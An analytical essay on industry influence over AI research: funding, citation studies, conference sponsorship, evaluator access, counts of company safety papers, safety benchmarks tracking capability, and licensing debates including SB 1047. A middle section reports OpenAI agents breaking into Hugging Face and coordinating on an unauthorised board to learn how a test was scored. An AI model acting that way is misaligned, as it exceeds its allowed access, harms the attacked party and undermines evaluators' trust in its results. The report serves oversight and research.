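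Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the resources behind AI research in a 2023 article in *Science*. According to *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary from MIT IDE, where two of them worked, industry increasingly dominates computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. The researchers estimated computing power roughly, from the number of parameters in a model. By this measure, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than universities' in 2021. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. They also held the top score on standard tests, alone or with a university partner, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020.

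Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out. In many sciences, universities do the basic research and companies apply it, but Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* describes how a few firms have begun to erase that division in AI. The same large model can be both a product and the object of basic research. The *Science* article recommends giving universities enough computing power, data and staff to audit company models and build alternatives. It doesn't call for them to produce a fixed share of the research.

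Universities also depend on what companies release. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture*, took a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language technology, and found that 87 used a pretrained model. Companies produced most of the models, datasets and previous best results from 2022 that the sampled papers relied on, but contributed to only 13.3% of that year's papers in the field's main archive. The paper presents this as at least three times the expected rate. However, 44 of the 100 sampled papers had an industry author, and against that baseline the excess is much smaller. Aitken and colleagues also say that reliance doesn't prove capture, and a university group that builds on a free company model may simply benefit from it.

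### Citations, insularity and recency

How much industry involvement a study finds depends heavily on what it counts. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* cites an analysis by Birhane and colleagues in which nearly 80% of the top-cited machine-learning papers examined from 2018–19 had a corporate author or funder. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers all 49,811 papers from ten conferences and counts only funding that authors acknowledged. Industry funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022. Its share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The paper's figures are a minimum, because authors forget to mention funding and may not mention free computing power.

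The study's headline claim is that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. The claim is based on the h5-index, the largest number h such that h papers from a five-year period have at least h citations each. The index was 570 for 4,801 industry-funded papers and 893 for 25,190 papers with public or non-profit funding. Dividing each index by the number of papers in the group gives the 12% and the 4%, but this division favours small groups. If 100 papers have 20 citations each, their index is 20, or 20% of the papers. A group of 1,000 such papers also has an index of 20, which is only 2% of the group, even though each paper is cited just as often.

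Median citations are a better guide, and industry-funded papers still lead with 86, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. But funding explains little of the variation in citations between individual papers. The study reports a correlation of 0.133 and concludes from it that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variance. That share is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

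To measure the field's preferences, Gnewuch and colleagues divided the citations each group of papers received by the number it would have received if citations were proportional to its share of papers. This ratio passed 1 for industry-funded papers in 2021, so other researchers now cite them more than their share would predict. Researchers may do so because the papers are useful as much as out of deference. For example, those who use PyTorch, a free software library from Meta, are likely to cite the paper that introduced it.

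Insularity is the tendency of papers to cite others in the same funding group. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers at a rate about 2 percentage points above the average across the three groups. Publicly funded and unfunded papers showed an even stronger preference for their own groups, which is hard to reconcile with the "greater insularity" in the study's full title. The difference in recency was also small. Industry-funded papers cited works that were 4.79 years old on average, against 4.92 years for papers with public or non-profit funding, a gap of about seven weeks.

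These measurements don't cover what a paper concludes, so a biased paper and an honest one can have the same funder, the same citation count and equally recent references. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who then worked at Microsoft, published evidence of racial and gender bias in commercial face-recognition systems, including Microsoft's. Anyone measuring industry influence by affiliation would count their paper as an example of it.

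Finding bias requires comparing what company-funded and independent researchers conclude about the same question, as medical researchers have done repeatedly. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) cites reviews of drug trials which found that company-sponsored trials were more likely to report favourable results. The trials' methods were often rigorous, and the bias came from selective publication and interpretation. AI has no comparable collection of studies, partly because researchers rarely test the same product in the same way.

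### An audit and its sponsor

Young and colleagues examined a paper accepted in 2021 by FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, where one might expect research critical of AI companies. The paper was an audit of software from Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with games and a predictive model. Pymetrics had funded the university team and agreed with it on the audit's scope. Four of the eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive.

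The audit tested whether the software met a US hiring guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If half the men pass, for example, at least 40% of the women should. The software met the guideline, and Pymetrics then advertised its product as "independently audited". The authors disclosed the funding and limits in the published paper, but the conference's reviewers read an anonymous version and may not have known about either. One of the auditors also sat on FAccT's Executive Committee.

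Young and colleagues suspect that nobody would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. That is plausible but only a guess, and they do not show that the result was wrong. Their stronger objection is that the company chose a test that did not cover whether meeting the guideline makes a hiring tool fair. This is closer to the tobacco council's method than fraud would be, because the funder helped pick the question, though the answer may be correct. However, this is only one case, so it cannot show how often funders do this at the conference.

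The FAccT conference also takes company money. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), which surveyed people involved in the conference, one participant complained that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". In *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (2023), which FAccT's leaders commissioned, Barocas and Hildebrandt found that companies had supplied 71% of the $365,000 in sponsorship for 2022, and that sponsorship covered nearly half of the conference's costs. A quarter of the Steering Committee's 72 members had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference. The committee still voted to reject Google and Meta as sponsors that year, but it accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns.

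Under FAccT's rules, sponsors pay into a general fund and have no say over papers, speakers or prizes. Barocas and Hildebrandt also give reasons for keeping sponsorship. Registration fees in 2022 fell almost $200,000 short of the basic cost of holding the conference, and higher fees would exclude students and people from poorer countries. Sponsorship also works a little like a tax on the companies whose products the conference criticises. But depending on this money makes it harder for the conference to refuse sponsors' demands, even those its rules forbid.

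Funding from charitable foundations would not remove the problem, because many of them got their money from technology fortunes and invest their endowments in the same companies.

### Grants and donors in AI safety

In AI safety, donors often have closer ties to the companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main donor to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has long been one of the largest funders of safety research. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board, and Moskovitz later invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds safety organisations, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

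An organisation that depends on these grants has a reason to avoid offending its donors, and a donor with shares in Anthropic gains if rules hurt Anthropic's competitors. But these ties do not predict what the donors will say. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, a pause that would have held back Anthropic as well.

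Companies also give money directly. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. That December OpenAI offered another $10 million in grants for outside work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Although trivial for the companies, these sums are large for a university group.

Lack of money also rules out some kinds of study. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them academics, and found that the main obstacles to research on human subjects were time, funding and access to participants. A company with millions of users has far less trouble finding them.

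Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used OpenAI's money to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, but its contract prevented Epoch from revealing the arrangement until about the time that OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and nobody has shown that it did. The secrecy still did harm, because readers judged the score without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test of its own model and had access to most of the answers.

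### Terms of use and a safe harbour for testers

A researcher with independent funding still needs access to the model. Developers of closed models generally forbid users to bypass their safeguards, but safety testers need to try. A developer that detects this can close the account and may have grounds to sue. Early in 2024 the artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney, an image-generation company, had banned him after he showed that its model would reproduce scenes from well-known films. Even a company that enforces such rules for good reasons can lose useful critics, because its systems may not distinguish a tester from a criminal.

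Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), and more than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support. AI companies would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Software companies have made similar promises to people who look for security flaws. AI companies would also commit not to suspend the accounts of good-faith testers, and would either let an independent body such as a university approve researchers in advance or give suspended testers a fair appeal.

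Someone looking for weapon-making instructions can also claim to be a researcher. Advance approval solves much of this problem, but it gives whoever does the approving power over the research. The proposal therefore recommends an outside body rather than the company, which can favour friendly researchers while appearing open.

Open weights solve part of the problem without requiring a promise from anyone. A researcher who has downloaded a model can attack it, alter it and publish the results without an account that the developer could close. This is one of the best arguments for releasing weights, but open weights don't help researchers study the most capable closed models or the filters and monitoring that surround a commercial product. Large models also need expensive hardware, so a university may be free to study one but unable to afford to run it. A safe harbour also has limits, since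 it protects testers from punishment but gives them neither computing power nor a view of what happens inside the company before release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some events can only be studied with the company's cooperation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, investigated what the agents had done. Both published reports on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. METR found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. It concluded that they had attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

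Hugging Face could confirm the break-in from its own systems, but the conclusion about motive depends on records of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI ran the agents. An investigator in this position relies on the company for complete records, and outside readers rely on both. The finding that about 700 agents had joined the attack was unflattering to OpenAI, which is some evidence that METR could publish bad news, but it doesn't show whether the records were complete.

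In METR's case, access is a bigger worry than payment. METR has said it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of models and computing credits. Redwood has relied mainly on philanthropic grants, including from Open Philanthropy, and has also published research jointly with Anthropic. Neither needs OpenAI's fees to survive, but both would find their work much harder if the leading companies stopped cooperating.

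Control over publication can matter even when the company pays the researchers nothing. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to check the report, because it had shared sensitive information. But a right to approve a report, unlike a right to remove trade secrets, also allows the company to hold back a conclusion it dislikes.

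In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch a model during training and see how staff use it, instead of receiving a finished version shortly before launch. They might also learn of incidents that the company would never have announced. But they would work under the company's confidentiality rules and would need the goodwill of the people around them.

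The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long placed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Plant owners pay fees that cover most of the commission's costs, but the commission employs the inspectors, decides what they examine and moves them to another site after at most seven years. An owner cannot dismiss an inspector over an unwelcome report. AI companies' pledges are voluntary, and the outside evaluators they invite in have no such protection unless the company grants it in writing. OpenAI's loosely worded promise of computing power for its Superalignment team left much open to interpretation. To protect evaluators, a contract would have to say who chooses and pays them, which records they can see, and whether they can publish a warning before a model's release if the company objects.

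## What company safety research covers and leaves out

A company that lets its researchers publish whatever they find still decides what they work on. Critics say AI companies study how models behave in the laboratory and avoid studying how their products affect users. Anyone can partly check this claim by counting published papers on each topic, but explaining the counts is harder.

### Five companies and six universities

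*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of company and university research. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers are by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). The study classes 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Its definition is broader than usual, covering bias, privacy and policy as well as alignment, and including post-deployment research, the study of AI products once people are using them.

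Papers often have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and his co-authors divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. This method, called fractional authorship, credits the companies with 1,527 papers and the universities with 3,578. A count of eight company papers may therefore represent twenty papers on which company staff were a minority of the authors.

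To find the safety papers, the researchers first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "testing", which roughly halved the collection. An OpenAI language model then judged from the title and abstract whether each remaining paper was about safety, and rejected about two-thirds of them. A model also assigned each safety paper to one of eight categories. The article names the model inconsistently (o3-mini in one passage, o4-mini in another) and does not report how often it agreed with a human reader.

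By this count, safety made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%), so the criticism has to be about the kind of safety research companies publish. Much of it concerned alignment or testing and evaluation. A rough AI-assisted estimate in the article suggests that only 15 to 35% of the testing papers examined products in use in any depth.

Strauss and colleagues then searched the generative AI papers for terms linked to eight high-risk subjects. They found 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output) and 217 academic papers (6% of the academics' output). The percentages in this table are each subject's share of all of that group's papers.

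| Subject | Company papers | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
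| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

### A shortfall of 28 papers

Nearly all of the difference between the companies' 4% and the universities' 6% comes from medicine and misinformation. On both subjects the universities published about six times as many papers as the companies, although they published only a little over twice as many overall. (The article's prose gives 57 academic papers on medicine, but its table gives 53.) The other subjects add up to 3.5% of company papers and 3.2% of academic ones. To match the universities' rate on medicine and misinformation, the companies would have needed about 28 more papers in just over five years. On hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and similar errors, companies published at twice the academic rate.

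The medical figure is also weaker than it looks. The search terms were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", and several of these universities have medical schools whose staff treat patients. Only 26% of the matching papers were safety research. A paper about a model that summarises clinicians' notes would count even if it never mentioned a danger, so the row mostly measures interest in medicine.

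Universities neglect the same subjects almost as badly. Of their 3,578 papers, 16 were on persuasion, sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and addiction. Strauss and his co-authors found nothing from companies or universities on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Even if profit explains why companies avoid these subjects, universities must have some other reason.

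This may be partly because the search missed papers. In March 2025, the last month of the sample, OpenAI and MIT researchers released studies of emotional reliance on ChatGPT, including a trial with nearly 1,000 participants. The behavioural search terms were words like "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy", which don't match a paper that describes its subject as loneliness or dependence.

The collection also leaves out some company work. The public database behind it contains no papers from Anthropic, so the researchers copied Anthropic's and OpenAI's papers from the companies' websites. They did not do this for Meta. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing. The researchers also excluded system cards, where companies often report their tests of persuasion. A count of publications also cannot include studies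 that companies do not publish.

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Their examples include OpenAI, whose early work on how people misused its models later gave way, they say, to work on existential risks and profitable applications. But readers can't tell from the counts whether commercial incentives, ideology or something else caused the gaps.

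The researchers also have interests. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the study, and its authors belong to the AI Disclosures Project, which campaigns for the kind of disclosure the article recommends. Readers should know this by the standard the researchers apply to companies, but it doesn't change the study's count, which others can repeat.

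### Eighty papers from three laboratories

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts a narrower category, technical research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, which excludes most work on bias and on products already in use. The researchers sorted the papers by hand and used a language model as a check. They found 80 such papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024.

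The largest group of papers, 39%, concerned better ways of using human feedback. In the basic method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Another 24% concerned mechanistic interpretability, which uses a model's internal numbers to work out what it is computing. Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs made up 13%, and tests for dangerous abilities made up 11%. Several topics had three papers or fewer.

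Companies may keep some of this work secret for good reasons, since a paper on defending a model can help people attack it. Delaney and his colleagues therefore also asked what a company would gain from each topic, such as a better reputation, help in meeting regulations, or more useful products. Training with human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more useful and far more pleasant to use.

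They judged three topics least likely to attract companies:

- **Model organisms** are simple models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, much as biologists study mice. The results could alarm the public, encourage regulation, and help a court find that a company knew about a danger.
- **Multi-agent safety** deals with accidents that arise when several AI systems interact. It is often unclear whose system is to blame, so no single company gains much by preventing them.
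- **Safety by design** means replacing today's training methods with ones that allow stronger guarantees, perhaps mathematical proofs. It could take many years and wouldn't improve current products.

The forecast for model organisms already had an exception, because Anthropic's researchers pioneered the method. In March 2025 Anthropic published another experiment of this kind, in which it gave a model a hidden objective and challenged teams of researchers to discover it. Delaney and colleagues left company values out of their analysis because they could not tell how values would affect the choice of topics, but Anthropic's work on model organisms suggests that values sometimes do affect it.

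The study found no papers on multi-agent safety, partly because its search missed relevant work. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, but its title contained none of the search terms. An earlier version of the study also missed relevant papers because of faulty code, which the researchers openly corrected. Whatever the true number was in 2024, hundreds of OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face, which was a failure of multi-agent safety.

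Delaney and his co-authors wanted to help governments and charities avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. Their count suits that purpose well, because a funder who finds an area with no company research doesn't need to know whether companies avoid it out of greed or lack of interest.

### One label per paper

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5%) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), and overtook ethics research, which stayed between 5% and 7%. The study doesn't separate company authors from academics, so its figures cover research by both.

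Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) accounted for 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 papers dealt mainly with biological risk, dangerous-capability tests, scheming by models, or ways to control untrusted models. These figures are hard to reconcile with either the complaint that safety researchers think only about doomsday or the claim that they are working to prevent it. But the study covers only the conferences' main programmes and omits preprints and company reports, where much of the work on dangerous capabilities appears.

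About 94% of the safety papers used automated measurements, while roughly 1% studied people and 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems. The preference for laboratory work therefore extends well beyond the companies, which weakens the argument that company profit explains it. However, companies also influence academics through funding and heavily cited papers.

Silva and Oduro offer a different explanation, drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the prosperous white man as if he stood for all humanity. On this view, researchers call a harm a "catastrophe" when it threatens him and "bias" when it falls on Black people. About 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Only 8 of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

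These results depend heavily on the coding. A language model assigned each paper to one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. The instructions defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and normally placed work on social bias in language models in that class. For example, a paper showing that a filter for toxic language wrongly flags African American English concerns both the failure of a safety measure and discrimination. Because it can have only one label, it would usually be classed as ethics, which leaves the safety class with no paper on the subject.

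The comparison of 11% with 78% has a similar problem. Mentioning catastrophic risk did not by itself count as mentioning harm to people, so a paper on preventing a man-made pandemic could be classified as not mentioning such harm.

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions produce part of the result, and they offer checks that rely less on the labels. Only 3 of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. This is better evidence, but the model that coded the vocabulary had already been given each paper's class. The place of publication is stronger evidence, because 55% of the race-focused papers appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers.

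The definition also affects how much research counts as safety. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those in Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* (2026), which covered many of the same conferences and counted robustness and related work as safety. Of the 1,882 papers in both studies that Roytburg and Miller labeled as safety research, Silva and Oduro's method classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The two studies agreed much more on ethics, where 81% of the labels matched.

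Roytburg and Miller mainly studied who works with whom. In a co-authorship network, a line joins two researchers who have written a paper together, so separate communities appear as clusters with few lines between them. According to Silva and Oduro, the study used such networks to show a separation between safety and ethics researchers. This separation may be another reason for narrow research agendas, since a company that recruits from one cluster will tend to acquire its interests too. But a network can't show why the clusters formed or which of them has the better priorities.

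### Safety scores that rise with capability

All these counts assume that a paper labelled "safety" is about safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested the related assumption that a better score on a safety benchmark (a standard test) means a safer model. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a general improvement in capability as progress on safety.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, reasoning and common sense. They put the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then calculated the weighting of the tests along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, or PC₁. A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its results:

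capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% means the reverse order, and 0 means no consistent relationship. All the safety benchmarks were scored so that higher meant safer.

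| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists automated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
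| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A developer could raise its scores on those just by training a bigger model. The weapons benchmark tracks capability just as closely but in the opposite direction, so a developer can't use a bigger model to look safer on it.

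The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, shows how the confusion arises. For a model that reports a single confidence level, it can be written as

(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. The first term of its Brier score, which measures calibration error, is 0, and its total score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but it scores about 0.05, and lower is better. The second model therefore looks much better calibrated when it is only more accurate. A measure that keeps only the first term had a correlation of 20% with accuracy, compared with 95.5% for the Brier score.

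Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can in principle avoid the problem by testing a safety method on a fixed model, which keeps capability roughly constant, but they say such norms tend to erode once a benchmark becomes popular. Their example comes from BBQ, a test of social bias. Its creators included questions whose answers are clear from the text as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that test for bias, yet Google DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as a safety measure. This is a real case, but the study doesn't measure how often companies do this.

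A correlation between safety and capability scores across models also can't show that they measure the same thing. Developers with the most money may train more capable models and also spend more on safety, so both scores would rise together even if the work were separate. Some benchmarks are also used for experiments. For example, researchers can use very hard science questions to test whether a weak supervisor can get correct answers out of a stronger model. Ranking models by their scores on those questions doesn't measure the supervisor's success, which is the result that matters in the experiment.

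The paper's senior author, Dan Hendrycks, had helped to create several of the benchmarks. Two of these, WMDP and MACHIAVELLI, did well, but so did several by other people, and his ETHICS benchmark did badly, with one of the highest correlations. Favouritism is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results.

The findings make the companies' 16% safety share harder to interpret. Human feedback was the largest topic in Delaney's count, and benchmarks of how much people like a model's answers are among those that track capability. A company with no interest in safety would probably have done some of this research anyway. The research may still make models safer, but it is weak evidence of what the company was willing to give up for safety.

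### Profit, expertise, data and belief

If commercial incentives shape what companies research, companies should study faults that put customers off and avoid subjects that expose them to lawsuits. Their high rate of publication on hallucinations fits the first prediction, because a more accurate chatbot is easier to sell. Copyright ought to be a good test of the second, but two company papers and three academic ones are too few to compare.

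Comparative advantage, the tendency to do what one is best equipped for, explains some of the same facts. Companies have the largest models and the most computing power, while universities have hospitals, law schools and social scientists. This difference explains the gap in medicine at least as well as the profit motive does, since AI companies want to enter the healthcare market.

Comparative advantage explains the counts for persuasion and sycophancy much less well. Companies hold the records of what millions of people ask their chatbots and how the chatbots reply, so they are far better placed than any university to study these effects. If comparative advantage explained what they published, they would have published much more on the subject than universities did, but the rates were about equally low. This is the best evidence for a commercial motive in the counts, though it rests on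 a handful of papers and an incomplete search. It is also unclear from the counts whether companies never did the research or did it and didn't publish the results.

A lack of data could explain why academics neglect the subject. Researchers outside the companies mostly have to work from reported incidents and a few released collections of conversations. They can question a public chatbot, but they can't see how a million users change over six months. The companies control access to that data, so the explanations based on data and profit are not entirely separate. A company that fears what researchers might find has a reason to withhold its records, but it also has a duty to protect its users' privacy.

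Many researchers also sincerely believe that the largest risks deserve the most attention. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called superhuman AI "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination" in 2023, after he had left Google and no longer answered to an employer. Delaney and his co-authors note that concern about large-scale risks was an important motive for founding all three laboratories they studied. Sincere beliefs can still serve a company's commercial interests, because the company can hire people whose research interests already suit its business without telling them what to conclude.

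Counting more papers by topic is unlikely to distinguish between these explanations. Records of which projects managers approved and refused would help, as would tracking researchers who move between companies and universities. Wider access to company data would be another test. Strauss and colleagues propose that approved academics receive limited samples of usage records, that auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and that regulators can demand the rest, with legal protection for companies and researchers who take part. If academics then published many more papers on persuasion and dependence, a lack of data had probably been holding them back. If companies refused to share data even with privacy safeguards and legal protection, the commercial explanation would look much stronger.

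## Licensing proposals and California's frontier AI bills

It is easier to find out what a company wants from a law than why it picked a research topic, because bills have published texts and companies take public positions on them. Between 2023 and 2026, the leading AI companies had to respond to a proposal for federal licences and then to four state bills. OpenAI changed its position more than once, so no single theory of its motives explains all of its positions.

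### Altman's request for a licence

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should regulate the most powerful AI models. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing any model above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". At the hearing he suggested a new agency that could grant and revoke licences. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported that the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, found him "night and day compared to other CEOs". The article argued, however, that the licensing plan wasn't ready to become law.

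*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made a detailed case for special rules on frontier AI models. It gave three reasons: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, safeguards on a widely used model are hard to make reliable, and models can spread quickly through theft, leaks or open release. Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere's research arm.

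The paper discussed two kinds of licence. Like drug approval, a deployment licence would require the developer to show that a model met safety standards before releasing it widely. A development licence would apply before training, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use unreleased models internally. This licence might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each large training run.

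Anderljung and colleagues thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities and might be excessive for the models of 2023. They proposed subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, and warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator is competent. They also suggested waiting periods before regulators could take industry jobs, to prevent regulatory capture. These caveats count against reading the paper as a plan to protect the authors' employers, but a legislature could adopt the licences without the subsidies.

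People with no AI models to sell also wanted licences. *Certified Safe* (2024) lists calls for licensing by Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, and by Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley, who proposed a licensing framework. Matheny objected to developers open-sourcing models that others could misuse.

### The objection from Ng and LeCun

At the end of October 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. The same week, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Both critics also had interests in the dispute, as Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models and Ng ran a fund that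 invested in AI start-ups.

The objection to licensing has a sound economic basis. A company that needs a licence must pay for tests and lawyers, then wait while competitors that already have one keep selling. A regulator might also refuse to license any open-weight release, since nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

Altman answered that small developers would be exempt, telling the senators that new rules should not hold back smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. That would protect a start-up that stayed small or bought its models from OpenAI, but one that caught up with OpenAI would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor. Because his threshold was based on capability, a company that found a cheap way to match the best models would cross it without ever becoming large. The exemption also would not help Meta or the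 many firms that depended on Llama.

By May 2025 Altman had reversed himself. Fortune (2025) reported that he asked senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and at the same hearing he said that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. The reversal is odd if OpenAI wanted licences mainly to keep competitors out, because cheap Chinese models were putting pressure on its prices at the time. The 2023 request is also weak evidence of sincerity, since Congress was nowhere near passing a licensing law and Altman earned a good deal of praise for requesting one without having to give anything up.

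### What SB 1047 required

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan before training, assess the risks before release, hire an outside auditor every year and protect employees who reported dangers, though it would not have required them to get a licence. It addressed "critical harms", such as a biological attack causing mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage.

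In its final form, SB 1047 covered a model only if training had cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, could do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a cluster of 25,000 would have needed nearly four months to reach the threshold. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38% of the threshold, for its largest Llama model of July 2024. That was the leading American open-weight model, and its successors could easily have crossed the threshold.

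Two parts of the bill worried open-weight developers most:

- **The shutdown duty.** A developer had to be able to shut the model down completely. Critics called this a kill switch, and no developer can operate one on a stranger's computer. Wiener narrowed the duty to copies that the developer controlled, which removed the impossibility.
- **Responsibility for modified models.** A developer had to take care that neither its model nor versions derived from it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If someone spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, the result became a covered model in its own right, and whoever had done the fine-tuning was responsible for it. Below that sum, the original developer still had duties.

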